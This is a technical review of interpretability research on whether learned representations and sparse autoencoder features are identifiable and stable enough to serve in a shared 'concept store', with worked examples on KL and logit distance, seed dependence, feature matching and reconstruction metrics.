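The diversity condition requires some $M$ of the difference vectors to be linearly independent, so that such invertible matrices exist. This takes at least $M + 1$ possible outputs. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer has too few, so its activations can vary in hundreds of directions without affecting the predictions. Equal predictions therefore do not constrain the activations in those directions.

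If this theorem applied to a concept store, one matrix would map every entry from one model to the other. But the theorem requires the two models' predictions to be exactly equal, and it covers only the final representation, whereas the refusal entry comes from layer 20, about halfway through its model.

### Nearly equal predictions

A usable version of the theorem would start from nearly equal predictions. The standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

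$$d_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)} ,$$

which is zero when the predictions are identical. Ordinary next-token training amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the model and its data. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have a KL divergence as small as one likes while no linear map relates their representations.

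A simplified, two-dimensional version of their construction uses two image classifiers with the same four labels. Each label has a vector $g$ of length 10. In the first model, the cat vector points north, dog east, truck south and ship west. The second model swaps the dog and truck vectors. In both, an image's activation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's vector.

For a picture of a cat, both models give cat a logit of 10 and ship a logit of 0. The original model gives dog 0 and truck −10, and the swapped model gives dog −10 and truck 0. Both put about 99.99% of the probability on cat and differ only in how they divide the remainder, so the KL divergence is 0.00045. The same is true for the other labels. But no linear map connects the two sets of activations, because the activations for cat and truck are exact opposites in the original model and at right angles in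 the swapped model, and a linear map would keep them opposite.

When Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the $g$ vectors from 3 to 18 in their simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 when a linear map connects two sets of activations and near 0 when they have no linear relation.

They also found a milder case in trained networks. Two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, while the other placed them between automobiles and horses. This pair shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. It does not test whether a near-zero KL divergence would, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1. The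 final representation had only two dimensions, which left little room to arrange ten classes. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

### Why closeness of logits is enough

In the toy example, the logits reveal the difference that the probabilities hide. Dog's logit differs by 10 between the models and so does truck's, a distance of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14$. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, measure this gap in general. They write $u(x)$ for the list of all the logits, shifted to average zero, and define

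$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert u(x) - u'(x) \rVert^2 .$$

They then prove a lower bound on the mean canonical correlation between the two models' final activations:

$$m_{\mathrm{CCA}} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m} .$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions, and $\mu_m$ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the $m$ directions in which they vary. The toy models have $m = 2$, $\mu_m = 100$ and $d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = 200$, so the bound guarantees only that the correlation is at least 0, while its true value is 0.5. If the squared distance were 10, the correlation would be at least 0.95. By a related bound, if a linear classifier can read a concept exactly from one model, the error of the best linear classifier on the other model is at most a constant times $d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2$.

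KL divergence can stand in for logit distance only when no probability is very small. If every output has a probability of at least $\tau$ in both models, with $\tau$ below 1/3, then

$$2\,d_{\mathrm{KL}} \le d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

In the toy example, $\tau$ is about two in a billion, and the upper limit on $d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2$ is roughly 350 million, while the true value is 200. In a language model with 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot be above 1/50,000, and most tokens in most contexts are far less likely than that.

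Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical effect through distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified synthetic bird pictures into 33 species. It had also learned to encode 33 attributes, such as crest colour, in a form that a linear classifier could read. The students were trained only on the teacher's species outputs.

| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy (linear classifier) | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
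| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would get about 0.03 of the attributes right. A developer who checked only species accuracy would think the KL student was an excellent copy, even though it had lost almost every concept that a store might list. However, the experiment does not isolate the mechanism in the theorem, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The KL student may have lost concepts partly because it was a worse match overall.

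Nobody has yet shown the same effect in language models. Matching logits has a drawback there, because the student must copy the teacher's scores for thousands of implausible tokens, and those scores may be mostly noise. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen linear similarity between networks trained in the ordinary way, which the weak KL bound cannot explain. They suggest that the early phase of training may contribute to this similarity.

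### Inner layers

Most entries in a store would describe inner layers, where the choice of coordinates is freer. Let $F$ be the part of the network up to the chosen layer and $G$ the rest. For any invertible function $h$, even a nonlinear one, another network could compute $h(F(x))$, then undo $h$ and apply $G$. The two networks would have identical outputs, but their inner representations need not be related by a linear map.

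Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, limit this freedom by limiting how much the later layers can distort distances. Suppose $G$ never stretches or shrinks a small distance by more than a factor of $1 + L$. They prove that, if the outputs are fixed and some technical conditions hold, any two perfectly trained solutions have inner representations that match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

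$$\epsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the representation and $c_D$ depends only on its number of dimensions $D$.

The bound is very loose. In three dimensions $c_D$ is about 18.8, so $\epsilon$ is smaller than the diameter of the whole representation only if the later layers preserve distances to within about 0.14%. For language models, the rigid conclusion also seems to need an extra condition. If the chosen layer is the final one, no later layers can distort distances, so $L = 0$ and the formula implies a perfect match by rotation. But the doubled coordinates in the earlier example give the same predictions as the originals, and no rotation maps one to the other. The theorem could rule out stretching at earlier layers only if some other condition ruled it out at the final layer.

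The qualitative prediction held in small networks. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then rebuild it) on handwritten digits, and varied how much the decoder could distort distances. Less distortion led to closer agreement between the two networks in each pair, but also to worse reconstructions.

They then measured existing pairs of larger models in which the two models had been trained separately on the same data. The figures below are the average distance remaining between matching activations after applying the best map of each kind, as a fraction of the diameter.

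| Pair | Reordering and sign flips | Independent component analysis | Rotation and overall scaling | Any linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, same size or different sizes (two pairs) | 0.197 and 0.218 | 0.145 and 0.175 | 0.109 and 0.104 | 0.036 and 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

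Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, which is generous. An error of 13% of the diameter, the distance between the two most distant activations, could be a large share of the distance between typical ones. The masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, did much better. All the figures come from the models' own training data. Those for the language models and classifiers are for the layer just before the output, so the table does not test the theorem on a language model's inner layers.

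### Choosing axes without comparing models

Fitting a rotation or a linear map requires activations from both models on the same inputs. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead estimates natural axes for each model separately. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, which leaves only the rotation unknown. It then picks the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. This works only if the coordinates aren't normally distributed, because a round cloud of normally distributed points looks the same from every angle. The order and sign of the axes remain arbitrary, but a simple matching step can settle them.

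In the table, ICA achieved 25% of the best rotation's improvement for the language models, 40% for the classifiers, and 59% and 38% for the two pairs of masked autoencoders. ICA therefore recovers some of the shared axes without access to the other model, but most of the ambiguity remains for language models. Two teams that each ran ICA on their own model and stored the resulting axes would still disagree about many of them.

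### Agreement between models and recovery of the truth

Even perfect agreement would not show that the axes mean what their labels say. Nelson and colleagues separate *statistical* identifiability, where repeated training gives the same representation up to a simple transformation, from *structural* identifiability, where the representation also matches real factors that generated the data. They illustrate the difference with a straight line fitted to data from a curve. If the truth is $y = x^2$ for $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone with enough data will find the same best line, $y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$, and nobody will have found the curve. (Other researchers use "absolute" identifiability for a stricter standard, on which the true process has to be one that the model could represent exactly.)

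Agreement between models is evidence that a store's entries are stable, but it doesn't establish what they represent. Two models might both learn "schmarmful" intent instead of harmful intent. An entry labeled "harmful intent" would then pass every test of agreement, even though the label was wrong.

Even when learned coordinates agree, showing that they match the true factors behind the data requires assumptions about the world as well as the model. Nelson and colleagues prove that an autoencoder followed by ICA approximately recovers the true factors if these are independent and not normally distributed, if the process that turns them into data roughly preserves distances, and if the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. On Shapes3D, a set of simple computer-drawn scenes, adding ICA raised the score for how far each coordinate tracks a single factor from 0.34 to 0.79. On MPI3D,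 which has photographs of a real robot arm, it raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44.

### What paired differences add

Concepts in text are often correlated, as truthfulness and harmlessness tend to be, so independence is a poor assumption. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) relies on sparse changes instead. Its method encodes the difference between two texts' activations, without labels for what changed. Going from "pretty pink round matte frame" to "ugly grey round metallic frame", for example, changes three concepts and keeps the shape and the object the same. If activations depend linearly on concepts, the unchanged concepts cancel out of the difference, and the autoencoder only has to account for the ones that changed.

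Reconstruction alone would determine the concept coordinates only up to an invertible linear map. Sparsity leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined. Suppose that half of the pairs differ only in language and half only in gender. With one coordinate for each concept, every difference has one nonzero entry. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, every difference has two, so a limit of one nonzero entry on average rules out the turned axes. If language and gender had changed together in every pair, both sets of axes would have needed two entries, and the limit could not have distinguished them. The theorem therefore requires that, for each concept, every other concept changes in at least one of the pairs where that concept stays fixed. It also requires the directions of the changing concepts to be linearly independent, so their number cannot exceed the dimension of the activation.

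Joshi and colleagues measured how well the learned coordinates matched labelled concepts in Gemma-2-2B, with 1 for a perfect match. On word pairs built to contain two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for Google's Gemma Scope SAE and 0.77 for a linear probe that used the labels. Its advantage over the SAE was smaller on pairs where only the language changed (0.91 against 0.86). These data sets suit the theorem because the researchers controlled what changed in each pair. The experiments used the final layer, where the linear assumption has the best theoretical support, but they also used many more coordinates than the theorem allows.

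On real prompts about refusal, the method scored 0.62, the SAE 0.61 and the probe 0.90. The probe's score means that the activations contained the labelled distinction, but neither unsupervised method gave it its own coordinate. One possible reason is that the pairs did not vary enough. Another is that refusal isn't a single factor in the model, as the several distinct directions that Joad and colleagues found suggest. In that case, even a method that met all its assumptions would have no single "refusal" coordinate to find.

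## Whether repeated extraction finds the same features

A difference of means is deterministic once the prompts are chosen, so anyone who runs the refusal entry's recipe on the same model with the same 64 prompts gets the same $r$. SAE training, however, starts from random weights, and its loss has many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small adjustment can improve. The seed, the number that fixes the random choices, determines which one training reaches. Changing only the seed would therefore give a store built from an SAE somewhat different entries, though researchers disagree about how different.

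### Matching two dictionaries

The features of an SAE come in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one run has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. Before comparing two dictionaries, someone has to pair up their features. The usual method takes the cosine between every decoder vector in the first and every decoder vector in the second, then looks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. (Both SAEs describe the same layer of the same model, so their vectors share one set of axes.)

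Take two dictionaries of three features each, with these cosines:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.10 & 0.20 \\ 0.15 & 0.55 & 0.60 \\ 0.05 & 0.58 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rows stand for the first run's features and columns for the second's. Pairing the features in order gives 0.95 + 0.55 + 0.50 = 2.00. The best of the six possible pairings instead matches the second row with the third column and the third row with the second column, which gives 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.58 = 2.13. With thousands of features there are too many pairings to list, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds the best one in a time that grows with the cube of the number of features.

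The best pairing has an average cosine of 0.71, but only one of its three pairs passes 0.7, the threshold that most work on this question uses. Each of the other two features has two almost equally similar candidates, so it is doubtful that either has a real counterpart. "Average similarity 0.71" and "one feature in three shared" are both correct summaries of the same matrix, though the first suggests closer agreement.

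Even a cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard for matching features. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Two features that meet it may well respond to the same kind of text but could give quite different readings on a particular activation.

### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30% of them on Llama 3 8B, and two with 32,768 features each shared 42% on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Training more SAEs on Pythia reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one still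 had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were good candidates for a store. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using only that description could tell where it was active 86.5% of the time. The feature paired with it in the other run, at a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. A store built from that run would probably have had no entry for the citations.

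Separately trained SAEs shared fewer features when their dictionaries were larger or when they allowed more active features per token, and shared more when they were trained for longer. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, thought this too pessimistic. They want researchers to report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction error, and they propose a score for it, the average cosine under the best pairing $\sigma$:

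$$\text{consistency}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(a_i, b_{\sigma(i)})\big| .$$

Because the score uses an absolute value, it counts two opposite vectors as identical. This can inflate the score, because the strength of an SAE feature is never negative, so adding a feature and adding its opposite are different edits. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M, and those with 65,536 features scored 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B.

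An average of 0.82 and an overlap of 42% need not conflict, as the small matrix shows, but the choice of measure probably doesn't account for the whole gap. In one pair of Pythia SAEs that Song and colleagues examined, 83% of the matched features had a cosine above 0.58. The settings also differed. Song and colleagues used half as many features on Pythia and took activations from the residual stream instead of from inside a layer. They also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the most consistent one. For TopK on Pythia this was 20 active features per token, the lowest number they tried. So 0.82 shows what a developer can achieve by tuning for consistency, and someone who tuned for reconstruction should expect less. (Song and colleagues also give a theorem under which all TopK runs must agree, but it requires perfect reconstruction and data that cover every relevant combination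 of features.)

SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well and still learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to that of the full run, but only 29% of the features matched by Paulo and Belrose's strict test. At 5 million tokens, only 2% matched, although the average decoder cosine was 0.45. The runs differed in their data but probably had the same starting weights, since two of the three example pairs listed in the paper have the same feature number in both SAEs. Runs with independent starting weights would presumably match less well.

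### A conflict over the type of SAE

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability one feature at a time. They trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their initial weights on layer 7 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

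They also compared types of SAE, and their ranking is almost the reverse of Song and colleagues'. In the table, the ReLU type penalises the sum of feature strengths, while BatchTopK limits the average number of active features across a batch of tokens. Explained variance is the share of variation in activations that the reconstruction recovers. The GPT-2 SAEs all had about 60 active features per token.

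| SAE type | Stable features, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Explained variance, GPT-2 | Consistency score, Pythia-160M (Song and colleagues) | Consistency score, Gemma-2-2B (Song and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 81% | 0.833 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 62% | 0.884 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| TopK | 52% | 0.892 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 52% | 0.892 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable than TopK. The most likely reason for the conflict is dead features, which almost never activate and so receive almost no training. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries on Pythia contained many dead features, whose vectors would not be expected to match between runs and so lower the average score. Gerasimov and colleagues gave dead features an extra training signal to bring them back into use. If this explanation is right, the low ReLU scores are weak evidence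 about the features in a store, which would exclude dead ones. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly.

### Which features come back

Common features reappear more reliably than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia, matched features that activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that activated more than about 27,000 times per million. This is a problem for an auditor looking for a rare concept. Song and colleagues similarly note that people might discount features for minority groups and less widely used languages just because they are inconsistent.

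Paulo and Belrose found many exceptions to this pattern, features that activated often but had no counterpart, so frequency alone isn't enough to decide which entries to trust. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that stability is highly predictable from six statistics that take little compute and come from a single TopK run. This could let a store's managers avoid training many SAEs.

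Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Unstable features tended to track spelling, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often tracked constructions and meanings. When Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones.

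Stable features also carry most of the signal that the model uses to predict text. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some of an SAE's features and put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them to compensate. Removing the unstable features still raised the model's prediction error only modestly, while removing the stable ones raised it far more. These results describe average behaviour on ordinary text, so a particular unstable feature could still matter a great deal on the few inputs where it is active.

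A control experiment supports using stability as a filter. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Language models could still write high-scoring descriptions of the features, but few of the features reappeared with a new seed. Someone who chose features by description scores alone could fill a store with entries from a model that has learned no concepts.

### Unstable features in a shared subspace

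A feature can fail to reappear even when both runs have found the same part of the model's activation space. Suppose the model uses a plane, and one SAE run covers it with vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees while another uses vectors at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every vector in the first run is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, a cosine of 0.5, so no features match by the usual threshold. Yet either set can rebuild any activation in the plane.

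Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained from different seeds find the same region but choose different axes for it. They used artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features in nearly every run. They recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time, although they did find the plane. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features fitted other runs' unstable features nearly as well as that run's own. Gerasimov and colleagues take these results as evidence that seeds often lead to different axes for the same region, but acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature.

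The region is large, however. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A region of several hundred dimensions is too broad to be an entry in a store. The store would need small subspaces, each belonging to one family of related concepts. Even in the artificial data, where the answer was known, a method for recovering the individual features in the plane only partly succeeded.

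Consistency scores can also be low when each dictionary is accurate. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones well, with a score of 0.95, but matched those from other runs less well, at 0.77. Each true feature had several good copies, and the best pairing between runs didn't always match copies of the same feature.

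### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

The runs discussed so far used dictionaries of equal size. Larger dictionaries tend to replace a broad feature with narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from earlier work, in which a single feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) became separate features for its letters, its digits and encoded ordinary text.

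Absorption is a related fault that makes an entry's readings wrong. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", which adds $2\lambda$ to the training loss. If the decoder vector for "lion" includes the starts-with-L direction, the general feature can stay off, and the SAE gets the same reconstruction while adding only $\lambda$. An entry described as "starts with L" would then read high on "lamp" and zero on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption probably isn't the main cause of seed dependence, though, since Paulo and Belrose found that sparser SAEs agree more between seeds.

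Leask and colleagues used such changes to argue against the idea that SAEs find a model's canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the smaller SAE had missed something, and if it got worse, the new feature duplicated what was already there. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger one.

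To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. This "meta-SAE" approximated each of the 49,152 features using about four of its own 2,304. It rebuilt the feature for Albert Einstein from parts that responded to scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. An SAE would learn such compounds because the sparsity penalty favours activating fewer features. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes separately, but a blue square then activates two. With nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one.

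The evidence on atomicity is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the remaining 45% could contain whatever is specific to Einstein. Even if a vector can be divided into readable parts, the model may not compute with those parts.

Song and colleagues answer the sceptics only on uniqueness, and they acknowledge that a consistent dictionary may still be incomplete. Leask and colleagues' case rests mainly on the other two properties, so both groups could be right. Careful training might produce the same dictionary every time at a given size but a different one at another size, and nothing in the model determines which size is correct. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. Choosing a dictionary size for a store therefore means deciding how detailed its entries should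 be, and its managers will have to justify that choice by the store's purpose.

### Attempts at more stable dictionaries

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that when TopK SAEs were trained on vision models with different seeds, their matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. They interpreted this as about half the concepts surviving and half being new, but it could equally mean that every matched pair had a similarity of about 0.5. To make the features more stable, they require each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights, which keeps the dictionary close to the data. Because this limits what the dictionary can represent, they also offer a relaxed version that allows small departures. They report that the relaxed version remains stable and reconstructs activations as well as ordinary SAEs do.

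*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the stability is an artefact. Both runs started from the same dictionary, made by clustering the data, so they agreed before training began. In its experiments, the archetypal constraint did not make runs with different starting points converge any faster. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope also started from the same seed, which probably helped an earlier project match features between layers.

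If everyone starts from the same published dictionary, they may all end up with the same entries, which is useful in practice for a store. But the agreement then comes from convention and is no evidence that those features fit the model better than others.

Other methods aim for agreement between runs that start independently. *Aligned Training* (2026), by the team behind the archetypal critique, attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to vary separately, and reports better agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, made small changes to the TopK design that improved stability and lowered reconstruction error. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, dropped the encoder and used optimisation to find the best few features for each activation. Their dictionaries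 were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six kinds of SAE. However, an entry no longer has an encoder vector for reading its feature, so each reading requires the whole dictionary and a new optimisation.

Switching to an older type of SAE takes less compute, but on GPT-2 the more stable ReLU type explained less of the variance (0.833, down from 0.892). Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of that loss by pooling features from many runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal SAE. During the extra training, some features drifted towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. The main drawback is that producing one dictionary requires training several SAEs.

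### What the store should hold

Single stable features are the best choice for most entries. Each should be listed with its reappearance rate, the number of runs used to measure it, and the cosine threshold, because a feature counted as stable at a threshold of 0.7 is only guaranteed to roughly resemble its match. Comparing strengths between two extractions requires either a much stricter threshold or continued use of the original vector.

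A store that held only features found repeatedly across extractions would leave out some of the rare concepts that people build such stores to find. An unstable feature isn't necessarily false. Its vector still gives a definite reading in the model, its description may be accurate, and an intervention can test its effect. But its instability undermines any claim that the model itself determines that exact direction.

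Where several unstable features clearly belong together, the store could record the subspace they share. The entry would be a matrix $U$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, and $U^{\top}x$ would give the coordinates of an activation $x$ within it. The days of the week are a plausible case, because Leask and colleagues cite work in which a group of GPT-2 features traced out a cycle for them. The entry could store the plane and mark each day's position, and it would remain valid if a new seed placed the axes differently. But it would not provide a single write direction, so anyone editing the model would have to choose a direction within the plane. Until there is a reliable way to find small subspaces in real models, these entries will be exceptions.

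If the feature for an important, rare concept doesn't reappear across runs, the SAE can still be used just to discover the concept. For example, if a feature from a single run seems to respond to requests for a particular poison, people can collect texts with and without such requests and compute the difference between the network's mean activations on the two sets. The entry would then depend on labelled examples that anyone can inspect and reuse, rather than on the seed that first revealed the concept.

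## How much of the model the stored entries and their descriptions capture

A store loses information about its model in two ways. The dictionary rebuilds each activation only approximately, and the description attached to a feature covers only some of what the feature does. Developers can measure the first loss fairly precisely, though the usual score can hide the errors that matter. The second is harder to measure because nobody has a list of correct descriptions to compare them with.

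### Explained variance

The standard score for a reconstruction is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar x \rVert^2} .$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $x$, and $\bar x$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always equals the average scores 0. The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It was between 11% and 17% for the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained.

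This score weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the model uses it. Suppose activations have a total variance of 1,000 and one direction, $b$, contributes 1, or 0.1%. The coordinate along $b$ is +1 when the model will refuse a request and −1 when it will comply, and the two cases are equally common. Later layers multiply the coordinate by 10 and use the result as the logit for refusing. The probability of refusal is then 99.995% when the coordinate is +1 and 0.005% when it is −1.

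A dictionary with no feature for $b$ could reconstruct everything else perfectly. The reconstructed coordinate would always be 0, and the explained variance would be 0.999. If the model ran on these reconstructions, it would refuse each request with a probability of 50%.

The training objective can favour this omission. One extra feature, active on half of the tokens, would correct it, with the decoder's bias supplying the −1 and the feature adding 2 when needed. This would reduce the squared error by 1 per token but add an average of $\lambda/2$ per token to the sparsity penalty, so the SAE has a lower loss without the feature whenever $\lambda$ is above 2.

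Rare concepts are even easier to lose. If a concept appears on one token in 1,000 with strength $a$, its variance is about $a^2/1000$. For that to equal 1, $a$ must be about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, which is also the typical distance of a whole activation from the average. So a concept can dominate the few activations in which it occurs and still account for only 0.1% of the variance. The 11% of variance that the better GPT-2 SAEs left unexplained could include about a hundred such concepts. This doesn't show that it does, but Smith and colleagues found that their SAEs' reconstructions lacked some of the information about harmful intent.

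### The splice test

A splice test replaces a layer's activations with their reconstructions, lets the rest of the model run, and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. This is closer to what a store's users care about than explained variance is. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the refusal example, the loss on the token that settles whether the model refuses rises from almost zero to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the test detects the error that explained variance missed.

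Researchers often convert the result into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the spliced loss 3.2 and the zeroed loss 11.0. Loss recovered is then 7.8/8.0, or 97.5%, which sounds excellent. But a model with a whole layer's activations wiped out is so bad that almost any reconstruction closes most of the gap.

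In a comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq proposed a harsher scale, the amount of training compute a model would need to reach the spliced loss. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.2, the splice in the example leaves the model performing like one trained with a tenth of the compute. Extrapolating from published scaling curves, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right scaling curve is typically hard to find, and reported usually measuring the plain change in loss. The estimate is two years old and may be too pessimistic for current SAEs, but the reasoning still applies. As Bushnaq pointed out, a dictionary with half, or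 even a tenth, of a model's features might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

A splice test also averages the loss over all the tokens tested, so a large error on a few of them barely changes the result. If the model decides whether to refuse on one token in 1,000, the rise of 0.69 there adds only 0.0007 to the average loss. A store's managers should therefore also run the test on text where a particular concept matters. For the refusal entry, they could compare refusal rates on the XSTest prompts before and after the splice.

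Jørgensen and Hansen edited a model without this loss by adding back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. That suits a writable store, but in a required store it would let the model's computation bypass the entries.

### Concepts that are not single directions

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still obscure how the model arranges a concept. Suppose a model places the times of day around a circle in a plane, as GPT-2 seems to do with the days of the week. An SAE could cover the circle with $k$ evenly spaced features, only one of them active at a time. A time that falls at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest feature leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ on a circle of radius 1. Averaged over the whole circle,

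$$\text{FVU} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/k)}{2\pi/k}\right) .$$

The SAE leaves 6.5% of the variance in the plane unexplained with 7 features, and only 0.6% with 24. Each of the 24 could have a reasonable description, such as "around three in the afternoon". A larger dictionary would divide the circle more finely and explain even more of the variance.

But the store would have no entry for time of day, and only the angles between the decoder vectors would show that 11 p.m. is next to midnight. Moving every time forward by an hour means rotating the plane, and no fixed write direction can do that because the vector to add depends on the starting time. Two coordinates would represent time of day exactly, which is another reason to store a plane. A manager who sees only a high explained variance has no reason to look for a plane.

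### Readable features in untrained networks

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The paper compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

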